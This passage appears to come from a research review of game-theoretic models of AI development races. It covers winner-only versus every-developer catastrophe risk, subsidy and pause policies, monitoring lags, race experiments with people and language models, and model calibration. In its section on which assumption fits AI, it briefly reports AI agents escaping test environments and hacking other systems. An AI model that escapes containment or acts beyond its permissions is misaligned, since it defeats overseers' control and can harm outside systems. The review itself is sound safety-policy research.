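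In a different test, Gan removes the hazard externality from the payoff, so every lab is still dangerous but counts all of its own hazard. In his baseline, this lowers the share of computing power that labs put into research from 50% to 3.1%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 33%. Removing the reward for arriving early instead, while labs still ignore two thirds of their hazard, lowers the probability to 12%. A common rule for all labs lowers it to 6%.

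### Letting the losers' systems fail too

In the original worked model, the danger ends when the first developer succeeds. Suppose instead that the losers also finish and deploy their systems, that each system fails independently with probability cx/(1 + cx), and that any failure destroys everyone's prize.

This version has the most sources of danger, but each developer slows down because its own system now puts the prize at risk in every race, including those it loses. Extra danger therefore harms it more. With three developers, the racing pace falls to 0.2, compared with 0.5 under winner-only risk and 1 in the original version. Each system has a 17% chance of failing, and the total risk is 42%, higher than the 33% under winner-only risk even though every developer is more careful.

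Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count in a different way. In their weighted average, γ is the winner's weight, so a γ of 1 is winner-only risk and a γ of 0.5 counts both states equally. When neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of

s = μ × [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)] / (2η × [F(μ) − F(0)]),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here η is enmity and μ is the size of the range from which capabilities come. F(μ) − F(0) depends on how much luck there is in the race, and equals 1 when the better performer always wins.

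The weight on the winner, γ, enters only through the factor γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η). When enmity, η, is 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces this factor from 1 to 0.55, so each state's safety level falls by 45%. In a race without luck where μ is 1.44, a value used in some of the paper's simulations, the safety level falls from 0.80 to 0.44 and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%. If states are so cautious that the formula gives a safety level above 1 in both cases, neither the safety level nor the risk changes.

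Emery-Xu and colleagues call the mechanism a public-good effect. When γ is 0.5, half of the benefit of a state's caution comes when its rival wins, and at an enmity of 0.9 a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1 to the state. The state therefore spends less on safety and more on winning. They draw a parallel with work on air pollution, which found that states have cut sulfur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides since 1985 because each state keeps a larger share of the benefit from cutting its own sulfur.

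Averaging accounts for part of the 45%, however. The weights add up to 1, so counting the loser's safety also means counting the winner's less. If we instead multiply the two states' safety levels, as for independent disasters, the same calculation gives a safety level of 0.88. Each state is then safer than under winner-only risk, as in the worked model, and the total risk is 23% instead of 56%. So the finding that states cut back on safety depends on the averaging formula as well as on the loser's involvement.

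A selection effect also raises the overall risk when each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. Weak states take more care than before, because their safety now matters even if they lose and they benefit somewhat from a rival's safe victory. The riskiest states are then those of moderately high capability, which win more often than weak ones.

If both states know both capabilities, the equations have no general closed-form solution, so Emery-Xu and colleagues solve them numerically. They keep enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, and vary γ from 0.5 to 1. They also try two values for the decisiveness of the race, which is how strongly a performance lead affects the odds of winning. A lead of 0.2 multiplies a state's odds by 2.7 at the lower value and by 7.4 at the higher. In both cases, risk rises steadily as the loser's weight increases.

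Some of that increase would happen even if the states didn't change their behavior. In a winner-only race without luck, the state that is behind chooses a safety level 1 − η times the leader's, or a tenth of the leader's when enmity (η) is 0.9. If the leader's level is 0.5, the laggard's is 0.05. The leader wins, so the chance of a safe outcome is 50%. Counting both states equally, without changing their choices, lowers that chance to 27.5%.

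### Letting the most reckless developer set the risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses a rule between these. Each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if any player's restraint is looser than an unknown threshold. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the least restrained player, and a second player at the same level adds no risk.

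In any equilibrium where players don't randomize, they all choose the same level of restraint, because a player that is more careful than its most reckless rival can improve its odds of winning by being less careful, without adding any danger. The level they can sustain depends only on the player that values winning most relative to avoiding a catastrophe, since the others follow if that player would relax its restraint one step further.

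Polborn also finds that the probability of catastrophe is highest with two players, provided that no player values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and a 1% lead in strength improves a player's odds by about 35%. In his example with a steadily rising risk, the probability of catastrophe is then 42% with two players, 39% with three and 32% with five. If a 1% lead improves the odds by only 3%, the figures are 7%, 6% and 4%. The danger of the technology at a given level of restraint does not affect the result, just as c has no effect in the worked model without discounting.

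These figures are for the safest equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to be as reckless as possible, because a player that is the only one to hold back reduces its chance of winning without reducing the risk.

Additional rivals have the opposite effect in Polborn's model from the one they have in the worked model. In both models, when there are more rivals, a small increase in speed or strength adds less to a developer's chance of winning. In the worked model, the same increase also adds less to total risk, because the developer is a smaller part of the field. In Polborn's model, a player that moves slightly ahead of a tied field raises the risk for everybody by the full amount, however many rivals it has.

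We can put Polborn's rule into the worked model by letting the fastest developer's pace determine the chance of catastrophe, whoever wins. Without discounting and with a loser's share of 0.5, the four versions give these risks:

| What can cause the catastrophe | Two developers | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner's system | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| Any developer's work, until the first success | 33% | 50% | 67% |
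| Any developer's finished system, including the losers' | 31% | 42% | 51% |
| The fastest developer's work alone (safest equilibrium) | 17% | 17% | 13% |

For three developers, the risk ranges from 17% to 50%. The two versions with independent dangers give higher risks than winner-only risk, while the fastest-developer version gives a lower one. Even when a model lets every developer cause the catastrophe, then, the result depends on whether a second developer adds risk and whether the danger continues after the first success.

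### How the assumption changes policy advice

Jensen and colleagues ask which of two players a government should help with cheaper computing power. They find that, under both independent and winner-only risks, a large enough subsidy to a single player makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidized player can afford to be safe. With smaller subsidies, the better choice can depend on who can cause the disaster.

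Their third claim concerns two players that differ only in how well they turn computing power into performance. The claim depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. At θ = 1, a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by about 1%, unless the player spends more on safety. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

Under winner-only risk, subsidizing the more productive player is better whenever θ is above −1. Under independent risks, it is better only if θ is high enough, and worse if θ is low. Jensen and colleagues explain that helping the stronger player widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut corners. With independent risks, that corner-cutting is dangerous whoever wins, but if only the winner can cause a disaster, it matters only when the weaker player wins, which the subsidy makes less likely.

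The fourth claim is that when players disagree enough about how hard safety is, it is always better to subsidize the player that believes safety is harder. This holds under winner-only risk, where a careless player that loses the race no longer matters, but fails under independent risks, where that player still adds its full risk. Even under winner-only risk, subsidizing the more careful player can make the outcome less safe when the players' beliefs are closer.

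In another example, one player expects twice as much harm from a disaster as its rival does. Under independent risks, subsidizing the less worried player is safer than subsidizing the more worried one at every value of θ shown. Under winner-only risk, this holds only for moderately high values. When its rival is subsidized, the less worried player cuts safety a lot, while the more worried player cuts it less.

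These claims rest on numerical checks, not proofs, and they only compare subsidies with each other. In the illustration of the third claim, one player is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of computing power. Giving no subsidy is the safest option there when θ is high.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar reversal for a limit on speed. It models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and whose safety research is half as productive. A monthly ceiling on the leader's risk lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if we count only the leader, but raises it from 80% to 97% if we include the follower. The ceiling slows the leader late in the period, when systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. The follower's part of the total rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

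These totals assume that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes the period. Gan also lets the follower's danger continue until it finishes, and the ranking of policies changes:

| Leader's policy | Danger ends at the first arrival | Each country's danger lasts until its own arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Twelve-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
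| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% for research, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |

The pause is the best of these policies if the leader's success protects everyone. Otherwise, the slowest pace is best. At that pace, the leader finishes only just before the other country, so it makes no difference whether the leader's success protects everyone.

### Which assumption fits AI

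Winner-only risk requires losing developers' systems to be harmless both before and after somebody wins. There is already evidence against the first part, at least for smaller harms. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. Neither company had won any final race, and the agents did damage during testing. These cases also count against an assumption in one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, that a firm's internal systems create no risk until it deploys them.

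However, the incidents were far from catastrophic, and both companies are among the leaders. We therefore can't infer from the incidents whether a developer well behind the frontier could cause a catastrophe.

The gap between developers matters because, if it is small, a follower soon reaches the capability that made the leader dangerous. On benchmarks, the best models with downloadable weights trail the best closed models by months. A lead that short gives the winner little time to stop its rivals or make their systems safe. But benchmarks don't measure danger, and the leading labs' unreleased models may be further ahead.

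The argument for winner-only risk is that only the most capable system is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Today's systems may be unable to cause one, however carelessly a developer runs them. Danger would then begin at some higher level of capability, and only the first developer to reach it could do irreversible harm. Polborn points out that Armstrong and colleagues also assume that all other groups stop work once one succeeds.

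Even with a high danger level that the leader reaches safely, rivals that arrive a few months later can still cause the catastrophe unless the leader can stop them or make their systems safe. Fudenberg and Koh's rule of counting only the frontier removes the need for the leader to do either, but only if followers don't make dangerous mistakes of their own.

The answer may also depend on the kind of catastrophe. Winner-only risk fits fairly well when a system seizes control because it is more capable than anything that could oppose it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a slower danger, in which successive disruptions from rapid AI progress weaken society until it breaks down. Many developers could contribute to that through their products, including developers that never lead. They also argue that technical alignment would remove only one of the five risks they describe, so a winner with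 a well-behaved system might not end the danger. A model that covers several of these catastrophes could use a separate rule for each.

For now, every-developer risk seems the safer starting assumption for a race with close rivals, and winner-only risk can serve as a comparison. Incident records could help decide between them. The records would have to cover near misses, such as agents escaping from tests, because nobody can wait for catastrophes. They would also need to include each system's capability and how much its developer used it. If followers have as many serious incidents per month of use as the leader had at the same capability, each developer needs its own hazard. If followers have almost none at levels the leader has passed, counting only the frontier is a better approximation. Records of shared causes would show how independent the developers' risks are.

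It is harder to find out in advance whether one developer's success would end the danger from the rest. Researchers could at least test whether a leading system can detect and contain failures in a rival's system, and whether the leader's safety methods work on other developers' models. If the answer to both is no, the follower's hazard should continue after the leader finishes.

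## Letting developers watch and respond to each other

In the worked model, each developer chooses a pace once and holds it, so its rivals never react. This leaves out an important reason for a developer to slow down, which is that its rivals may notice and slow down too.

Suppose three developers are racing at the equilibrium pace of 1.03, with a discount rate of 3% a year. Each has a payoff of 0.33. If one slows to 0.5 and the other two don't, its payoff falls to 0.31. If the other two follow, its payoff rises to 0.44.

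The other two would each do better by staying slightly faster than the rest, but a threat can give them a reason to follow. Suppose all three work at the joint optimum of 0.10, on the understanding that they will all return to 1.03 if anyone goes faster. The threat is credible because 1.03 is a racing equilibrium. A developer that cheats gains until its rivals notice, and then its payoff drops from 0.56 to 0.33. Cheating leaves it worse off if the rivals notice within about 4.6 years on average. The slow race lasts only about three years on average, so even poor monitoring is enough to deter cheating here.

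Fudenberg and Koh study such reactions in two papers. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume whenever they like.

### When stopping is permanent

In the basic version of *Racing to Ruin*, each of the two firms sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped follows the rule given earlier and continues as long as its proportional gain in profit is greater than the hazard.

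The gain depends on how advanced the rival is. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival makes another step at least as valuable as a less advanced one does. Write G(t, s) for the proportional gain at technology level t when the rival is at level s. These gains set the two limits on the frontier described earlier:

- a floor, the first t at which G(t, 0) ≤ λ(t), where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point
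- a ceiling, the first t at which G(t, t) ≤ λ(t), where a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and about to stand still

In one example, the value of the market to a firm grows at a rate of 30% per unit of its own technology, and its market share depends on its lead. With one choice of parameters, a firm that is level with its rival gains at a rate of 80% per unit, because each step forward also wins it customers. With the growing hazard from the earlier cliff-edge examples, the floor is 1.9 units, where the chance of disaster is 44%, and the ceiling is 3.5 units, where it is 78%.

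If the firms could commit to stopping together, neither would gain market share from another step, so they would stop when the hazard reached 30%. That happens after one unit, with a 22% chance of disaster. Perfect observation therefore limits the race, but the limit can be far beyond the best stopping point for the firms. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for this example, both firms continue to the ceiling.

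The proof of the ceiling works backwards. Suppose both firms have reached the ceiling and are still advancing. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because the hazard of continuing alone is at least as high as the gain. The first firm can predict this, so it knows that stopping will end the race with the two firms level. The best case for continuing is that its rival stands still, and even that would be worse than stopping now, so the first firm stops.

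The same reasoning applies to more than two firms. If one of three firms stops, the other two are in the position just described, so they stop as well.

The firms can't agree to stop together at a point below the ceiling. If both planned to do so, each firm would gain by stopping a moment later, because its rival would then be stuck and the firm could profitably advance alone. In every equilibrium, the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different points below it.

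### When news of a stop travels slowly

If a rival takes time to learn that a firm has stopped, the firm is worse off in the meantime. Its technology stands still while the rival's improves, and the danger continues.

Fudenberg and Koh analyze this delay using the earlier example, in which the hazard rate is a constant 1 a year. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50%, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25%. A firm's future is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both firms stop, 1.18 times if both race forever, and 0.74 times if it stops and its rival never does.

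The value of stopping first is between 0.74 and 10, depending on how fast the news travels. It exceeds 1.18 if the average delay is less than 15 years. At an average delay of 15 years, the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before a disaster. The firm would still take that chance, because stopping together is worth much more than racing.

When developers learn more slowly what the others are doing, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Stopping together is also still an equilibrium, so disaster can be avoided. A lower hazard rate makes racing less dangerous, so stopping is harder to sustain. If the rate is 0.6 instead of 1, the longest workable delay falls from 15 years to seven.

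When news travels faster than that, every equilibrium eventually ends in both firms stopping. But each firm would prefer to stop second, since it can build a small lead before it learns that its rival has stopped. Both therefore hold out past the ceiling in a war of attrition, each hoping the other will stop first. Fast news keeps this war short because the lead from holding out shrinks in proportion to the delay in news, while each extra week of joint racing does as much harm as before. With these numbers, if news takes a month on average, each firm plans to hold out for roughly a month.

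### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. Both firms know the probability that each is rational, and Fudenberg and Koh use this probability as their measure of trust.

Firms can coordinate in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope that its rival is rational and notices in time, or both can stop on a date they both expect. The second way requires less trust, but each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

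In the same example, with news taking two years on average, there are three zones of trust:

| Chance that a firm is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Rational firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop immediately or race forever; both are equilibria |
| Above 17% | Immediate stopping is an equilibrium, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever |

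In the top zone, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most (a/b)², where a is the odds that a firm is rational at the zone's lower edge and b is the actual odds. If each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, this upper bound is about 4%.

Faster news doesn't always help, because it makes both stopping first and waiting for proof more attractive. Suppose a firm has an 8.3% chance of being rational. If the average delay in news is longer than 2.3 years, rational firms can stop together on an expected date. If it is between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because too many firms would wait for proof. If it is under seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

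These levels of trust are low because racing is so damaging in the example. "High trust" doesn't mean that the outcome is safe. An irrational firm never stops, so a single one makes disaster certain. At the lower edge of the top zone, the probability that both firms are rational is only 3%, so the chance of disaster would be 97% even if every rational firm stopped immediately. Each firm would need a 71% probability of being rational to bring that chance down to 50%.

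### When firms can pause and resume

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm chooses a speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. A firm's profits grow at a rate of α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's, where α is larger than β. Pacing means advancing at g, the speed of the safety threshold, so there is no danger. Racing means advancing at full speed.

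Two firms that start level at the threshold and pace forever each have a value of

1 / [r − g(α − β)]

per unit of current profit. If they race forever instead, their value R gives a formula for the effective hazard, the constant rate equivalent to the growing one:

effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

The two cutoffs come from comparing profit growth with the effective hazard. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is smaller than this difference, both firms are better off racing, and they do not pace forever in any equilibrium where their choices depend only on their current positions.

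The second cutoff concerns a firm that leads at the threshold and faces a rival that always races. If the leader races instead of pacing, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. The β term drops out because the rival advances at full speed in either case. When the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader prefers to pace even though its rival races, so it is no longer an equilibrium for every firm to race.

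Both racing and pacing are equilibria when the effective hazard is between the cutoffs. In the earlier example, where pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.34 to two level firms, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the discount rate to 3. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.

Now suppose one firm starts at the threshold with a small lead and considers pacing until its rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time. Racing from the beginning is worth 0.3448 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if both firms pace once the rival has caught up, but only 0.3396 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again. The leader therefore does better to slow down if it expects the rival to pace after catching up, but has no reason to slow down alone if it expects a race.

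The pacing equilibrium works without an explicit threat. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader waits unless the frontier is too far above the threshold. Firms that are level pace at the threshold and pause if they are moderately above it. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and expose them to too much danger.

Faster safety progress favors pacing, as do greater danger and more patience. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.4 above the threshold, with α and β as before. If safety advances at half of full speed, only racing is an equilibrium. At 70% of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, so pacing becomes possible. At 85%, they fall to 0.15 and 0.3, and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, some racing equilibria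 remain even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing, but only where pacing is already worth at least as much as racing. Either firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff by racing, so no threat can leave it with less.

Cooperation between the firms may also be less safe than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that under some conditions firms can earn more than the pacing payoff by taking turns to race, each waiting while the other advances. The threat of an all-out race keeps them to this arrangement, which at times puts everyone in danger.

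### When progress is hidden until deployment

In the model so far, each firm can always see its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh also let new systems stay hidden for a fixed lag, L. A system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

A firm can now race in secret while its rival paces. The rival sees the first sign only after a lag L, when the firm already has a lead of (1 − g)L, and the firm keeps that lead if both race from then on. A longer lag therefore makes racing in secret more profitable. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can't be sustained if the lag exceeds a critical value, L*.

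With a constant hazard above the threshold and the same values of α, β, g and r as before, their formula gives:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 time units |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

A racing firm gains one unit of capability per time unit. At a hazard of 0.9 and the critical lag of 0.61, a secret racer gains a lead of 0.30 units, which raises its profits about 36% above those in a level race. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm has no reason to race against a rival that paces, so pacing doesn't depend on monitoring. Universal racing is still an equilibrium at every lag, however short.

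In *Racing to Ruin*, the delay means that a rival learns too late that a firm has shown restraint, while in the other paper it learns too late that a firm has broken an understanding. Outside evaluators who report on a company's internal systems would help with the second problem. Fudenberg and Koh give the evaluation group METR as an example.

### When the follower's work is dangerous too

In both papers' main models, only the frontier creates hazard. An appendix to *Racing to Ruin* instead lets the hazard rise with the number of firms still advancing. The ceiling still exists for any number of firms, and it depends only on the hazard that one firm creates by advancing alone. The backward reasoning still works because the last active firm faces this hazard.

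But the total danger can be much greater. Suppose each firm in the market-share example creates the full hazard independently. The ceiling is still 3.5 units, but the cumulative hazard of reaching it doubles. If both firms reach the ceiling, the chance of disaster is 95% instead of 78%.

The appendix doesn't cover slow news or doubt about the rival, but the constant-hazard example is easy to extend. The conclusions from here to the end of this discussion of the follower's danger are inferences from the two models, not results that Fudenberg and Koh prove. Write λ₁ for the hazard when one firm is advancing and λ₂ for the hazard when both are. With α and β again standing for the effects of a firm's own progress and its rival's, a firm whose rival never stops has a value of

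- 1 / (r + β + λ₁) if it stops
- 1 / (r + β − α + λ₂) if it races forever

A firm does better to stop whenever λ₂ − λ₁, the danger its own work adds, is greater than α. Under the frontier rule, this difference is zero while the firms are level, so a firm that stops alone removes no danger and needs its rival to notice and follow. If each firm instead adds a hazard of 1, and α is 0.5 as before, a rational firm stops whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to observe or trust its rival. The race to disaster caused by slow news therefore depends heavily on the frontier rule, though an irrational rival would still cause a disaster.

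Under the frontier rule in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that is behind can race without adding danger. Fudenberg and Koh use this to show that a trailing firm should race against a racing leader (Lemma 8), that a follower should race to catch up in the pacing equilibrium (step 5 of Lemma 9), and that universal racing is an equilibrium at every deployment lag (step 1 of the proof about lags).

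They also use the fact that a racing firm in the lead determines the hazard, whatever its rival does. This fact determines the payoff a racing firm can guarantee itself (Lemma 5) and the value of racing in secret (steps 3 and 4 of the proof about lags). Lemma 7 sets an upper limit on what a trailing firm can earn. That limit would still hold if the firms' hazards were added together, but two racing firms that were level would no longer reach it.

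Suppose each firm above the threshold adds a constant hazard h, so two racing firms create a total hazard of 2h. The payoff from a joint race depends on this total, so pacing becomes possible when 2h reaches (1 − g)(α − β), the same cutoff as before. But a firm that slows down removes only its own h, so racing remains an equilibrium until h exceeds (1 − g)α. The total hazard at that point is twice the old cutoff.

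With the earlier numbers, racing and pacing are both equilibria under every-developer risk when the total hazard is between 0.5 and 2, compared with between 0.5 and 1 under the frontier rule. At a total hazard of 1.8, each firm has a value of 0.40 if both pace and 0.263 if both race. A firm that paces while its rival races has a value of 0.256, so it does better by racing too. Firms can therefore be stuck in a race under every-developer risk at hazard levels that would end the race under the frontier rule.

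Hidden progress also becomes a bigger problem. At a total hazard of 0.9, the critical lag falls from 0.61 to 0.20 time units, because a firm racing in secret faces only its own half of the hazard until its rival responds.

These figures assume that the hazard doesn't grow with distance above the threshold. If it does, a follower already above the threshold adds more danger as it catches up. The leader then has less reason to wait, which could make the pacing equilibrium harder to sustain when firms start far apart.

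### How people and language models play a race game

The models assume that firms calculate their best replies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests how people behave in a simple race. It analyzes 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also gave a higher payoff in the round itself, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

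Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that would erase their whole payoff from the game. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. It applied only to a player who won or tied, and a setback did not reduce the other player's payoff.

The average payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round show what the incentives were:

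| Own choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The table makes the first result less surprising, because at both risk levels a player choosing between constant Safe and constant Unsafe play does best by matching the rival.

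The main findings come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds that the participant would play Unsafe next by about 83% in the fullest regression. Participants who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more later, but this link was only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

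The evidence that falling behind causes unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out the first-round choice. If the participant had just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of an Unsafe choice. Position is also hard to separate from habit, because a player can fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the rival.

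Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language-model endpoints and added versions with three to five players. As in the human experiment, only a winner or tied winner faced the setback. Before interpreting the models' choices, they used 41 short questions to test whether each model could recall the rules, follow the state of the race and calculate payoffs.

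Models that recalled the rules well could still fail at other parts of the task. Some choices also changed when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or relabeled the answers, although the game was the same. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond very differently to a rival's last move or to their own position. These results make it risky to use language models as stand-ins for rival developers, even when their average behavior looks human.

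Adding players had no single effect in the larger games. These games are hard to compare with each other because adding a player changes the payoff from playing Safe as well as the amount of competition. The players divide a fixed benefit each round, but the number of points deducted for playing Safe stays the same. If everyone plays Safe, each player gains 0.33 points a round with three players and loses 0.2 with five.

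Neither study tests the hazard externality, because only the player who takes a risk can be harmed by it. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among their limitations. A direct test could compare their game with one in which either player's setback wipes out both payoffs, whoever is ahead. In that version, always playing Unsafe against a rival that does the same would still pay better than always playing Safe at all three risk levels. But at a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always play Unsafe would keep their money only 16% of the time, compared with 40% for each player in the original game. Any difference in behavior between the two games would help show how people respond when the risks they take also endanger a rival.

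## Setting the numbers and testing their influence

Calibrating a model means choosing its numbers so that it reproduces a few known facts. There are almost no such facts about races to dangerous technologies, so modelers use judgments instead. Some of a model's results are then only restatements of those judgments.

### How Gan sets his baseline

Gan starts from five targets and uses most of them to fit a parameter:

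| Target | Origin | Parameter that Gan fits to it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months at full speed | AI Futures Project | Speed of research |
| 75% catastrophe probability at full speed | AI Futures Project | Overall scale of the hazard |
| 40% under a safety-case regime | AI Futures Project | Yield of safety research |
| Three labs | AI Futures Project | None |
| Racing labs put half of their computing power into research | Gan's assumption | Contest sensitivity, κ |

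Every number except the research share comes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for regulating AI companies. In the example, outside assessors judge that a full-speed period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In a safety-case regime, assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which lowers the chance to about 40%. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain and gives the numbers "for the sake of example".

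Besides the discount rate, the size of the prize and the late timing of the hazard, Gan assumes that half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard and that computing power doubles every six months.

To fit the yield of safety research, Gan treats the 40% as the result of the 12-month pause described earlier, which has to cut the hazard still ahead from 1.386 to 0.493. If σ is the safety knowledge gained per month, then

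e^(−12σ) = 0.493 / 1.386 = 0.356, so σ = 0.086.

This step is questionable because the safety-case regime does more than provide time for learning. The AI Futures Project also expects it to make companies use safer designs, monitor their systems and withdraw models that misbehave. If those measures produce part of the reduction, a year of learning removes less hazard than Gan assumes. His fit fails if learning supplies less than about four fifths of the cut in cumulative hazard, because the pause would then leave the probability at 49% or higher.

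### Which results are findings

Racing labs in Gan's baseline finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan chose κ to make labs race at the pace that produces both numbers, so neither is a finding.

The same is true of the contest's part in the racing hurdle. Gan sets κ to cover whatever discounting and the hazard externality don't explain, so the contest accounts for 94% of the difference between the racing and joint hurdles regardless of how strong competition really is.

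One observed pace can't separate the sensitivity of the contest from the size of the prize. The racing hurdle contains only their product, κπ, so these combinations all give the same race:

| Prize, relative to what each lab keeps anyway | Prize share π | Fitted κ, per month | Effect of a one-year lead on a lab's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.150 | 6.1 times |
| Three times (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.075 | 2.5 times |
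| Nine times | 0.75 | 0.050 | 1.8 times |

The cases differ in how rivals respond when one lab slows down slightly. Gan's formulas imply that rivals speed up when the prize equals what they keep anyway, slow down when it is nine times that amount, and don't react in the baseline. To tell these cases apart, a modeler would need separate evidence about the prize or how much a head start is worth.

What does follow from the calibration is the set of results already given for labs without the contest, the hazard externality or both:

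| | With the contest | Without the contest |
|---|---|---|
| With the hazard externality | 75% in 18 months | 12% in 55 months |
| Without the hazard externality | 33% in about 37 months | 6% in 69 months (joint choice) |

### Why the order of removal matters

Racing raises the risk 69 percentage points above its level under the joint choice. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If he removes the externality first, the contest accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

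The order in which the forces are removed matters because each makes the other stronger. The contest alone adds 27 points to the joint choice's risk, and the externality alone adds 6. Another 36 points appear only when both are present, since a lab that counts a third of its own hazard responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. Removing either force eliminates those 36 points, so the force removed first is credited with all of them. Averaging the two orders splits them equally, which is a reasonable convention but not one that any fact about the race requires.

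Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed catastrophe probability of 25%. The contest's share of the gap falls to 69% if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, for an average of 44%. On average, then, the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

That reversal depends on refitting κ. With less danger, the value of a month at a 50% research share falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, so a much weaker contest keeps the labs at 50%. The fitted κ drops to about 0.01, and a one-year lead then improves a lab's odds by only 12%. But κ describes how the market rewards an early arrival, and there is no obvious reason for a safer technology to change that. If κ stays at 0.075, the labs go to the 95% limit under Gan's formulas, with a risk of about 29%, and the contest's average share rises to about 87%.

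### Where the fit fails

No value of κ can make 50% research an equilibrium if the full-speed probability is below about 11.8%. The value of a month at that research share is proportional to the full-speed cumulative hazard. It is 8.25% when the hazard is 1.386, so it falls to 0.75% when the hazard is 0.126, which corresponds to a probability of 11.8%. Below that probability, discounting and the externality push labs past 50% even without a contest. Gan would need a contest that penalized early arrival to keep them at 50%.

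The fit also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, because the value of a month then no longer rises with research around the 50% share, as in the earlier nine-month case. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 in the nine-month case, the labs go to the 95% limit and finish in seven months.

These limits matter because the 18-month figure is uncertain. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the same period have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

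### Which inputs matter most

| Change to the baseline | Racing | No contest | Joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 12% | 6% |
| Full-speed probability of 25%, κ refitted | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 36 months at full speed, κ refitted | 75% | 10% | 4% |
| 9 months at full speed, κ unchanged | 77% | 16% | 10% |
| Three quarters of the hazard is state hazard, κ refitted | 75% | 13% | 7% |
| Racing labs put 25% into research, κ refitted | 66% | 12% | 6% |
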